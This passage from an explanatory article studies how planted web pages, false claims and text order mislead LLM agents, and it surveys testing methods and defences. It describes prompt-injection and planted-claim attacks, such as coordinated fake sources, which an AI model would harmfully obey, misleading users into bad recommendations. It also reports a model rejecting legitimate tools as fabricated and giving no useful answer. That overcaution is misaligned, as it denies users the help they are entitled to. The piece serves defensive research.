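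The planted text also overwrote the field's original contents. In the calendar task, the user wanted the room number, and the planted text replaced the event's location. An agent that needed the missing information had a reason to click apart from any persuasion. The rival's notice in the hotel example is different because the booking terms remain available on another page.

The researchers also tested the effect of relevance by changing at most a fifth of the wording so that the text referred to the user's task. Across six models, the success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. The test was small, and DeepSeek-R1 clicked slightly less often on the food-delivery task after the change. The paper calls these the two most vulnerable tasks in the benchmark, but their original success rates were far below the overall average of 25%.

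### Claims that become recommendations

The planted texts in TRAP were all meant to get the agent to click something. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that can succeed without any command. They counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the attacker's product or service to the user.

The test used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The agents could search any number of times. A program answered each search with up to ten real Google results, but could replace one or three of them with planted pages. It always did so for the first search, so the success rates don't measure how easily an attacker can get pages into search results. Thirteen models answered every question with each of six kinds of planted content. The table gives the average success rate and the rate for Gemini 3 Flash, the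 most vulnerable model.

| Planted content | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Commands hidden in a page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Statements of supposed fact hidden in a page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that looks like an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

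The first two rows compare commands to the agent with claims that present evidence for the product. Chen and colleagues hid both in the same parts of the same pages and changed only the type of text. Commands succeeded in 2 of 572 runs and claims in 14. Eight of those 14 were on Gemini 3 Flash, so the difference comes mainly from one model. Still, it is consistent with the much higher rates in the last three rows, where the pages contained no commands. Models may have learned to disregard commands on web pages without learning to doubt the claims they find there.

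Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 0.8% of runs. The two models seemed to resist for different reasons. Claude often pointed out that some search results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4 mini searched little, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on prior knowledge.

### More sources, but not later ones

In tests on Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages and their position in the list. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two that seemed to agree independently, and 77% with three. Showing the same institutional page two or three times made almost no difference, so the number of apparently separate sources mattered more than repetition.

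Placing three planted pages at the top, middle or bottom of the results had no significant effect (p = 0.27 for pages that agreed independently and 0.89 for pages that cited one another). This is only modest evidence against a recency effect, because the test covered one model and a limited number of questions, and a ten-item list is short compared with everything an agent reads during a long task.

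If this carries over to the hotel agent, the rival would gain more from two more websites repeating his claim than from being on the last page the agent opens. The agent would need to check whether the sites got their information from different sources, because it can't tell this by counting them.

### Partial influence and excessive caution

Attack success rates leave out cases where an agent resists recommending a product but still gives a worse answer. Chen and colleagues had another model rate, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's aim, and compared this with the answer given without planted content. Among failed attacks that used pages citing one another, 15.0% still moved the answer by at least 0.3.

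An attack that rarely succeeds on one set of questions may still succeed on another. In a further test, users asked for help choosing a skill, an add-on that gives an agent new abilities, for an agent program such as OpenClaw. Three planted pages recommended a skill that didn't exist. In 18 cases across three such programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the fake skill, but GPT-5.4 mini did so 17 times and GPT-5.5 did so 16 times. GPT-5.4 mini had almost always resisted the planted products. It may have done so by relying on its own knowledge, which would have helped it less with skills that were new to it.

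Claude's caution made it less useful. In ten OpenClaw cases without any planted pages, it never gave a useful answer, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini gave a sound answer in all ten. When four cases were changed so that the skill would only read information, not act on it, Claude stopped rejecting the legitimate options but still gave no useful answer 75% of the time. The same problem occurred with the true refund notice.

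The samples were small, and GPT-5.4 mini judged all the answers, including its own. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same judgement on every answer in a sample of them, which makes a large judging error less likely.

### A false warning before or after a list

Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, compared the same text at an earlier and a later point in the context. They asked models to rank seven products, job postings or holiday rentals. One listing said it did not involve a particular ingredient or contract term, which was true because the ingredient or term was invented. A separate text, written like a summary of academic research, falsely described that ingredient or term as harmful. The researchers measured how often the listing with the statement ranked in the top two.

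The false warning came from the user before the list, from the user after the list, or as a search result after the list. The first two versions differ only in the warning's position, and the last two only in its apparent source. The table shows averages across the models for listings in the middle of the list.

| What the model read | Beauty products | Supplements | Jobs | Rentals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
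| The listing's statement, no warning | 39% | 23% | 40% | 41% |
| Warning as a search result after the list | 56% | 35% | 50% | 46% |
| Warning from the user before the list | 100% | 99% | 93% | 71% |

Placing the user's warning after the list instead of before it made the warning significantly less effective for most models on at least one kind of listing. This is evidence against the idea that later text has more influence. Davidson and colleagues suggest that an early warning primes the model. The causal mask may explain this, because the model can use the warning while processing the listings only if the warning comes first.

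The warning usually had even less effect as a search result than as user text in the same late position, so its apparent source mattered as well as its position. The search-result condition was the least effective of the three but also the most realistic, because an agent can look up an unfamiliar term from a listing only after reading the listing.

The order of the listings had a separate effect. With the warning, the supplement that made the statement reached the top two in 53% of runs when it was first in the list, 35% when it was in the middle and 32% when it was at the end. Without the warning, the rates were 39%, 23% and 15%. The warning added 12 to 17 points at every position, but most of the models' tendency to rank early listings higher was present without it.

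### Suspicion without resistance

Davidson and colleagues also examined samples of the reasons that models gave for their rankings. Claude Opus 4.8's reasons identified the text as attempted manipulation more often when the warning came late: in 1 of 200 samples when the user's warning came before the list, 44 of 200 when it came after, and 15 of 200 when the text was a search result. Other models' reasons rarely did so in any condition.

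Models that noticed the warning was fake did not always ignore it. In one case, Opus called the warning fabricated and still moved the listing up. With beauty products, it often checked the other ingredient lists and found that none contained the invented substance, but it could still count a listing's explicit statement that the product was free of it as an advantage. When the researchers directly asked whether the warning was genuine, seven of the eight models called it fake in 98 to 100% of trials. Being asked is a hint that something may be wrong, and a model ranking products doesn't get that hint.

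Models differed widely, which the averages in the table don't show. When the warning appeared as a search result, it influenced Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on most kinds of listing. GPT-5.4 mostly ignored it, and often ranked the listing no higher than it did without any intervention. The Claude models were therefore among the more vulnerable here, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been the most resistant to planted products and fake skills. GPT models showed the reverse pattern with the skills. These studies used different versions of the models, but they give little reason to expect one developer's models to resist every kind of false claim. Letting the models reason for longer had little or no effect in most cases.

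Telling an agent to distrust unfamiliar terms would not solve the problem, because models have trouble telling new concepts from invented ones. The researchers asked models to rate how real various concepts seemed, then calculated how often a real concept would be rated higher than an invented one. A score of 1 means always, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.98 to 1.00 for long-established concepts but only 0.56 to 0.71 for those that first appeared in 2026, after their training data ended. The hotel's true notice might likewise seem invented to an agent.

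Such an attack could also comply with the rules of many online marketplaces. Davidson and colleagues reviewed the listing rules of 15 platforms, including Amazon, LinkedIn and Airbnb. All required sellers to describe their own offers truthfully, as the statement did, and none banned content designed to steer an AI agent.

### Persuasion before an unrelated task

In the tests so far, the planted text was related to the agent's task. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent of something unrelated to its task changes how it later works, an effect they call persuasion propagation. They first asked an agent for its view on a controversial topic, such as climate engineering. Then they argued for the opposite view, held a neutral conversation of the same length, or added nothing. The agent then researched one of five topics on the web or solved one of five programming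 problems. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025.

In the study's main result, agents took 56% longer on web research and visited 16.3% more web domains after persuasion than after the neutral conversation. The results are quite different when the comparison is with no prior conversation.

| Average per task | No prior conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
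|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: duration | 83.1 s | 61.5 s | 95.9 s |
| Web research: searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Web research: domains visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Programming: duration | 21.4 s | 51.0 s | 25.2 s |

Compared with agents that had no prior conversation, persuaded agents took only 15% longer and visited slightly fewer domains. In programming, the neutral conversation more than doubled the time, while the persuasive one added less than a fifth. The neutral conversation produced the unusual results in both tasks, so something about that conversation could explain much of the reported effect. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that persuaded agents largely behaved more like agents with no prior conversation.

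Other results make it doubtful that persuasion was the cause. Web activity increased whether or not the agent had changed its view. Agents that were easier to persuade did not show reliably larger changes in their later work, although the measure of how easily they could be persuaded was noisy. GPT-4.1 nano ended up with a different view in 51.5% of trials without a persuasive argument, compared with 63 to 69% after one.

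When the researchers instead told the agent directly, just before the task, that it held a certain belief, its activity changed in the opposite direction. It averaged 3.2 searches, compared with 4.4 when told it rejected the belief and 4.3 with a neutral instruction. The number of domains hardly changed.

These results suggest that earlier conversation can affect how an agent works, even when the topic is unrelated. They are weak evidence that being persuaded causes this effect. They also don't show that the changes made the work worse, since a longer search can be more thorough or less efficient. The agents researched poorly in every condition, visiting only two or three domains on average despite instructions to visit at least five websites.

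### What developers report

Developers regularly test their models against planted instructions before release. The results depend heavily on where the agent works and how many attempts the attacker gets. The technology news site VentureBeat reported results from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's document on the model's capabilities and safety tests, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

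If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would reach about 79% after only eight attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.178)^8 ≈ 0.79

The need for 200 attempts suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some cases and nearly always failed in others. The success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve, and it doesn't show which tasks are risky.

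Attacks succeeded less often against later models. According to the news site The Decoder, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described that model's result as the lowest on the benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November.

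Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence, if the scenarios were independent and representative. Attackers may also use methods that the testers did not try.

These rates aren't broken down by where the planted text appeared or what kind of persuasion it used. They are also weak evidence of how well agents resist false claims. Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, but a false research summary could still influence how it ranked products. The hotel notice is more like that summary than like a planted command.

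### Cases outside the benchmarks

Researchers have redirected agents in products that people use. The TRAP paper cites a 2025 demonstration by security researcher Johann Rehberger against ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Text in a discussion on GitHub, a site for sharing code, led the agent to a website that collected the user's private data. In another 2025 case, found through security audits, text in Reddit posts misled Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

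Such demonstrations show that the risk extends beyond cloned websites. But researchers look for cases that work, so the number of demonstrations does not indicate how often ordinary tasks go wrong. The demonstrations also don't show whether the late position of the text contributed to their success.

Benchmark success rates cannot fill this gap either, because nearly all the tests ensure that the agent can encounter planted text. In real use, the rate also depends on how often an agent comes across such text.

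Suppose, for illustration, that an agent read planted pages in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. At the 31.4% average success rate that Chen and colleagues measured for Gemini 3 Flash, about 3 in 10,000 tasks would end with the attacker's recommendation. How often an agent reads planted pages can vary widely between users. An agent that only reads its owner's files may almost never encounter such text, whereas one that compares hotels reads pages by strangers with a financial interest in its choice.

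## How can one test whether an agent's decision depends on the order of what it reads?

A tester can give the agent the same evidence in two or more orders, keep everything else fixed, and compare its decisions. A decision is position-invariant if it stays the same in every order. For the hotel agent, the tester would run the task once with the booking terms before the notice and once with them after it. If the agent books the rival's hotel only when the notice comes last, its decision depends on the order.

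The test is difficult in practice because an agent can change its decision by chance, its own actions determine part of what it reads, and it can make the same wrong decision whatever the order.

### From swapped answers to shuffled evidence

One can change the order of the material and see whether the decision changes, a method that comes from research on models as judges. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked three models which of two answers to a question was better, then swapped the answers and asked again. GPT-3.5 had written both answers, so they were often about equally good. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. In later experiments, the researchers counted a win only if the judge preferred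 the same answer in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. A survey, *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), credits them with this procedure and reports that many others have adopted it.

The effect of a label can be mistaken for an effect of position. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases when the prompt called the assistant that wrote it "Assistant A", but in 11.2% when the prompt renamed the two assistants. A tester who swaps two hotel pages therefore also has to check whether labels such as "source 1" are causing any change in the agent's choice.

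Swapping the order of answers is still common practice with LLM judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presents every pair of answers to the judge in both orders. In a sample of 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%.

The same model's bias can change direction from one task to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini mostly preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. On a set of text summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected 329 of its verdicts, and 273 of those favoured the summary shown last. A tester therefore can't assume that a bias measured in an earlier study applies to hotel bookings.

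Other researchers use more than two orders. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a test of shopping agents in which the order of eight products was random in each of 500 scenarios per product category. Shuffling the products shows how position affects choices on average, but to find out which individual choices depend on order, a tester has to show the agent the same scenario in more than one order.

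Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models that process both text and images. They presented each item in up to six orders and counted it as changed if the model gave more than one answer. Even the most stable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer on 13.4% of items, averaged over five kinds of material. Adding orders can raise this rate but never lower it, so results from six orders are not comparable with results from two.

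*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) reports the difference in a model's accuracy between the best and worst orderings of the items, on tasks in which the model processes many items together. The difference was at least 40 percentage points for every model. This measure is useful for security because it shows how bad the worst ordering can be, but it gives little information about a typical one.

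### Measuring the effect on a counterclaim

Two orders are enough to test a single counterclaim, and two measures describe the result:

order gap = adoption rate when the counterclaim comes last − adoption rate when it comes first

order-dependence rate = share of items whose outcome differs between the two orders

A positive order gap indicates a recency effect, and a negative gap indicates a primacy effect. The order gap compares what a model decides, whereas the recency gap described earlier compares how well it recalls early and late facts.

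Suppose a tester runs 100 booking tasks in both orders, with these invented results:

| | Adopted when first | Not adopted when first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted when last | 25 | 21 | 46 |
| Not adopted when last | 6 | 48 | 54 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

The agent adopts the counterclaim in 46 tasks when it comes last and in 31 when it comes first, so the order gap is 15 points. But the order changes the outcome in 27 tasks, because the agent adopts the counterclaim only when it comes last in 21 tasks and only when it comes first in 6. The order-dependence rate counts all 27 of these tasks, while the order gap subtracts the 6 from the 21.

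McNemar's test checks whether the gap could be due to chance. It uses only the 27 tasks whose outcome changed, since the other 73 don't favour either order. If neither order favoured the counterclaim overall, about half of the 27 changes should go each way. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from that:

(21 − 6)² ÷ 27 = 8.3

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 8.3 or more about 0.4% of the time. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that this agent adopts the counterclaim more often when the counterclaim comes last.

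If the 27 changes had split 14 to 13, the order gap would be one point and the statistic would be 0.04. Order could still have decided more than a quarter of the bookings, but a tester who looked only at those two numbers might conclude that it doesn't matter.

This happens in real tests too. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, used 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, each offering the agent two ordinary tools and one whose description contains an attacker's instruction. They ran every case twice, with the attacker's tool first in the list and then last. The table shows their results beside the invented example, counting successful attacks for the real models instead of adopted counterclaims. The last three columns for the two real models are calculated from the published counts.

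| Agent | Succeeded only when last | Succeeded only when first | Order gap | Order-dependence rate | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 21 | 6 | +15.0 points | 27.0% | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 84 | −18.8 points | 23.3% | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 36 | −2.5 points | 15.5% | 1.6 |

Llama had a strong primacy effect. Order changed the outcome of 62 attacks on Qwen, even though its two success rates were close, at 62.8% and 60.2%. These results are for a short list of tools, and a model may treat a series of web pages differently.

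By the same measure, the health questions that Han and colleagues used have an average order gap of −11.1 points.

### Separating order from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can make different decisions in two runs with identical input. McNemar's test allows for this when used to check the direction of an effect, because random changes should go both ways equally often. But random changes still count towards the order-dependence rate.

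If an agent adopts a counterclaim with probability p regardless of order, two runs will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 18% when p is 0.1 and 50% when p is 0.5, so in the second case the agent would seem to depend on order in half of all tasks.

To estimate how many decisions change by chance, the tester repeats the test without changing the order. Suppose the agent's decision changes on 12 of the 100 invented tasks even though the counterclaim comes last in both runs. Then chance could account for about 12 of the 27 changes, and the other 15 or so suggest an effect of order.

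Paruchuri and colleagues ran this control on two Gemini models. On difficult medical questions with several passages of evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 20% of items across six different passage orders and on 11% across six runs with the same order. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 21% and 15%. For both models, more than half of the apparent order dependence could have been due to chance.

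Subtracting the disagreement rate within one condition from the rate between conditions can also miss a real effect. Bounite and Iklassov give the example of an attack that succeeds 50% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. Two runs in different conditions then disagree half the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6), as often as two runs in the first condition. To detect the 10-point difference, the tester has to run each order many times and compare the success rates.

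The number of repeats needed depends on the agent. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 simple tool-calling tasks ten times each at the lowest randomness setting. The result changed at least once in only 0.7 to 2.7% of tasks, depending on the model. Agents that reason before acting can vary far more. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, found that two runs of such agents from the same starting point differed up to 35% of the time in whether they followed a planted instruction. On three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B needed 3 to 11 runs per task for the majority result to match its more likely behaviour 90% of the time.

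A test can also be repeatable and still depend on order. The program that runs Agent Security Bench puts its tools in an order that depends on a number Python normally picks at random when it starts. When Bounite and Iklassov fixed this number, which kept the order the same, their locally run agents gave identical results every time. When they changed it, up to 17% of an agent's results changed, while its overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 points.

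Running the same task more times also can't replace testing more tasks. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) points out that repeating an identical request to a deterministic model only gives the same result again. Even if the model's output varies between runs, a hundred runs of one hotel booking show how the agent handles that booking, not how often order would matter across different bookings.

### Freezing a run before the decision

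An ordinary question-answering test fixes what the model reads, but an agent partly chooses what it reads. A hotel agent that reads the notice first may book elsewhere without opening the terms. Its context then differs in content as well as order, so comparing this run with one that contains both pages is a poor test of the effect of order alone. Rashidi's experiment had a similar problem because many agents finished before they reached the later planted text.

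One way to test this is to record a run up to just before the decision, swap the order of the two pages containing the evidence, and let the model continue from there. Because the model receives both pages in every version, any consistent difference in its next decision comes from their order.

Researchers already use parts of this method for other purposes. Jia and colleagues replay an AgentDojo run until the agent has just received a planted instruction, and check that the rebuilt prompt matches the original exactly. They then let the agent continue from there four or eight times, with its tools working normally. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) replays a search agent's recorded steps, removes one document from a list of results, and observes what the agent does differently afterwards. A tester could swap two documents instead.

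A tester can swap only items that don't depend on each other. In the hotel task, the list of rooms has to come first because the agent needs it to find the other pages. The tester can swap the terms and the notices, as long as each tool call moves with its output. If the agent wrote "the terms allow cancellation" before opening the notices, that comment would make no sense in the reversed version, where it hasn't read the terms yet. The tester can leave such comments out of both versions or have the agent write new ones, but with new comments the result also includes any effect of order on what the agent wrote.

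Some text changes meaning when its position changes, so it can't be used in a test that reorders what the agent reads. Paruchuri and colleagues excluded 52 of 70 items in one set of image questions because the wording referred to an image's position. A test would need to exclude a hotel page that says "this replaces the terms above" for the same reason. A dated notice can be moved safely because the date shows when the hotel issued it, whenever the agent reads it.

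The tester also has to confirm that the text reached the model in full. Bounite and Iklassov found an extreme case in which Agent Security Bench reported an attack success rate of 0% for a run where the server had rejected all 400 requests. No model had read anything, so the run gave no evidence about whether the attacks would succeed.

*ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) comes closest to testing whether order affects an agent's decisions. Four models received the same three genuine reports in one of two orders and then chose among three companies, for a backup provider in one task and a shipping partner in the other. The reports arrived one at a time, and the model could revise a provisional choice after each. The prompt included instructions to weigh all the evidence together and not to treat the order of arrival as meaningful. The table shows how often each model chose one particular company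 in 30 runs per order.

| Model | Backup, original order | Backup, changed order | Shipping, original order | Shipping, changed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 83.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the models chose a backup provider, the same change of order shifted GPT-5.6 Sol's and Gemini's choices in opposite directions, so averaging over models would have hidden much of the effect. The results don't show how common such large effects are, because there were only two tasks and Vashagh had selected the changed orders using GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the variation was also due to chance. Claude chose one backup provider 46.7% of the time in one set of runs with the original order, but 26.7% of the time in a separate set of 15 runs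 with the same order.

Vashagh also put all three reports into a single prompt, with ten runs per order. Changing the order then raised how often GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shipping company from 0% to only 20%, while it raised how often Claude chose the backup provider from 0% to 100%. Results from a single prompt can therefore be quite different from those of a run in which the agent reads and responds step by step. The hotel agent reads its pages one by one, so a tester should present them that way.

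The rest of the context also needs to stay in its usual place. Jia and colleagues moved the tool descriptions from the start of Qwen3-8B's context to just after the newest tool output. In banking tasks, this typically moved the end of the planted instruction from near the end of the context to about a quarter of the way through, and the share of runs in which the agent at least partly followed the instruction fell from 48% to 29%. The fall looks like a recency effect, but it could also have come from the unusual layout or from the other instructions that now sat between the planted text and the decision.

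A tester can't use a frozen run to measure how order affects the agent's earlier choices, such as which pages it opens. That requires complete runs in which the agent acts freely, scored with both the overall and the conditional success rate.

### Why testing one place can mislead

Even a careful order test covers only the places where the tester puts the text. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (May 2026) measured the effect of this choice by giving 13 models the same planted text in either a tool's output or its description, on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through the output and 6.8% through the description. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 8.8% and 74.6%.

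A tester who tried only tool outputs would therefore choose Gemini as the safer model, and one who tried only descriptions would choose GPT-4.1. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) switched order between the two tests. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank in one test did little to predict its rank in the other.

Only some models had a large hidden weakness. Testing only tool outputs underestimated the higher of a model's two success rates by 9.1 points on average, but the median was just 1.4 points. Without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, the average fell to 2.1 points. Still, the only two models with success rates below 10% through tool outputs were both above 10% through descriptions.

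Testing attacks in only one place can also make a defence look better than it is. On banking tasks with three models, repeating the user's request lowered the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%. For attacks through descriptions, the rate was 51.1% without the defence and 54.6% with it.

These comparisons don't isolate order, because tool descriptions also have more apparent authority than tool outputs. The study covers only these two places and mainly one family of planted texts. A more useful test for the hotel agent would cover the places where strangers can write, such as guest comments, listings and messages from hotels, and vary the order separately within each.

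### Consistent but wrong

An agent that believes the false refund notice in every task and every order is position-invariant, so its order gap and order-dependence rate are both zero. A model built to be unaffected by order would also score zero on both, whether or not it believed the notice.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three example judgements to the prompt, but they warned that higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy. Bounite and Iklassov reordered the evidence given to seven models that approve or block an agent's actions. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its decision least often, on 7 of 98 proposed actions, but the test had no correct answers to compare with, so its stable decisions could still have been wrong.

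Consistency and accuracy often go together. Among the 18 models Paruchuri and colleagues tested, the more capable ones changed their answers less often. But the majority answer from six orders had an average accuracy of 64.0%, compared with 62.9% for a single answer, so most of the errors evidently did not come from an unlucky order.

The tester therefore needs to score decisions against the facts and include legitimate updates as well as false notices. The table shows four imaginary hotel agents in a test with equal numbers of true and false notices. The agents read half of the notices before the terms and half after.

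| Agent's behaviour | Order gap | False notices rejected | True notices accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every notice | 0 points | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ignores every notice | 0 points | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Believes the page it read last | 100 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Checks the current terms | 0 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The order gap identifies only the agent that believes the last page, and overall accuracy identifies only the agent that checks. If all the notices in the test were false, the agent that ignores everything would get a perfect score.

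Such a test is fair only if the agent can tell true notices from false ones. The tester could change the booking terms between the agent's first visit and its decision, but only in the version where the notice is true. The agent's tools would have to keep working after the frozen part of the run so that it could reload the page.

The agent may then open the terms again or ask the user, instead of accepting or rejecting the notice. The tester should record this as a separate outcome and let the run continue to the booking. Otherwise an agent that stops to check would get the same score as one that ignores the notice.

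## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Developers can now stop most planted commands with modest drawbacks, but false claims are much harder to stop. Some defences keep the order of the evidence from affecting a model's answer, but a false notice can still mislead the model wherever it appears. In tests with false data, only the strictest control over what may influence an agent's actions blocked every attack, and it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by more than half.

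### Repeating the user's task

The simplest defence is to repeat the user's request after each tool output. The last thing the hotel agent reads before it acts is then the request for a refundable room rather than the notice. If a model gives extra weight to recent text, that weight now goes to the request. Developers call this prompt sandwiching because the untrusted text lies between two copies of the request.

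Dhouib and colleagues tested it on Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. The first two rows of the table show attack success rates, and the last two show scores on tool-use tasks without any attack. AgentDyn is a benchmark in which tool outputs may also contain legitimate instructions the agent must follow.

| Test | Gemma, undefended | Gemma, request repeated | Nemotron, undefended | Nemotron, request repeated |
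|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attacks | 39.5% | 34.1% | 11.7% | 6.3% |
| AgentDyn, attacks | 53.4% | 56.1% | 17.6% | 11.9% |
| BFCL, no attack | 57.0 | 33.0 | 30.0 | 19.0 |
| WorkBench, no attack | 55.9 | 54.9 | 21.3 | 12.9 |

Repeating the request nearly halved the attack's success rate on Nemotron in AgentDojo but did little for Gemma. Both models also became much worse at some harmless tasks. Dhouib and colleagues do not explain why, but the models may treat the repeated request as a new one and start over.

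Other tests also found that the benefit depends on the model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adding a reminder to the prompt cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 22.6% to 4.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, but only from 50.4% to 45.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reminder didn't reduce the number of tasks either model completed when there was no attack. In AgentDojo tests by *PromptArmor* (2025), 29.9% of attacks succeeded despite a repeated prompt. None of these results shows that recency causes the benefit, since a second copy of the request might help wherever it is.

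Repetition is also poorly suited to counterclaims. The rival's notice doesn't conflict with the request for a refundable room, so repeating the request gives the agent no reason to doubt the notice.

### Judging the claims side by side

An agent could instead hand the disagreement to a separate model call that sees only the two conflicting statements and their sources. This call would contain no earlier answer from the model and no pressure from a user. Kim and Khashabi found that most models dropped fewer right answers when they compared two answers side by side than when a user objected afterwards. They tested the models on exam questions, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to two web pages.

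The order of statements still has an effect in a fresh context, because one of them has to come first. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose the better of two responses to reasoning problems. Qwen1.5-110B chose correctly 90.0% of the time when the better response came first and 73.0% when it came second. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 87.8% and 80.3%.

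As with model judges, the program can run the comparison in both orders and accept the verdict only if it is the same each time, which takes two short model calls. If the verdicts differ, the hotel agent should reload the booking terms or ask the user. If they agree, both could still be wrong, since neither call includes any information beyond the two pages.

### Treating documents as an unordered set

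Two pages have two possible orders, but ten pages have more than 3.6 million, so trying them all is impractical. Some researchers have instead changed the model's computation so that page order cannot affect the result.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* introduces PINE, a method that needs no training. PINE changes the two parts of a transformer that depend on order, the causal mask and the position encoding. It lets every document attend to every other, not just to earlier ones, while words within a document still attend only to the words before them.

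PINE then repositions the documents. When the model processes a document, PINE treats it as the last one and arranges the others by their relevance to it, with the most relevant nearest. It calculates relevance from attention scores without position information. When the model processes the refund notice, the booking terms will probably be nearer than the list of rooms, and when it processes the terms, the notice will probably be nearer than the list. None of these steps uses the original order, so the output is the same for any order. Wang and colleagues prove this layer by layer.

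Llama 3 70B also answered questions with one relevant passage among 10 or 20. Compared with the ordinary model's average over different positions of the relevant passage, the model with PINE was 1.2 points more accurate with 10 passages and 2.0 points less accurate with 20. PINE took about twice as long as normal to compare two responses and about eight times as long to read 20 passages, though the code was not optimised for speed.

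A simpler approach stops the documents from attending to each other. This also removes the effect of order, but it prevents the model from using one document to interpret another. On the reasoning comparisons, Llama 3 8B scored 56.5% with a method of this kind and 73.4% with PINE.

Later methods have reduced the extra computation, but mainly for short answer options. *Set-LLM* (2025) describes a model that is also provably unaffected by order. The model requires fine-tuning but no extra computation when it runs, and it has been evaluated only on multiple-choice questions.

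*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on decision models, which read a question with a list of options and return a probability for each. Developers use such models for steps like choosing an agent's next tool call. The researchers measured average accuracy over several orders and worst-case accuracy, the share of questions the model got right in every order tried. The table gives averages over seven datasets.

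| Method | Average accuracy | Average minus worst case | Computation per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 1 pass |
| Average over 2 random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 points | 2 passes |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points | 8 passes |
| Shortlist, then average over rotated orders | 68.5% | 0 points | 14 to 32 times the tokens |
| Tree attention, added without retraining | 66.8% | 0 points | 1 pass |
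| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 points | 1 pass |

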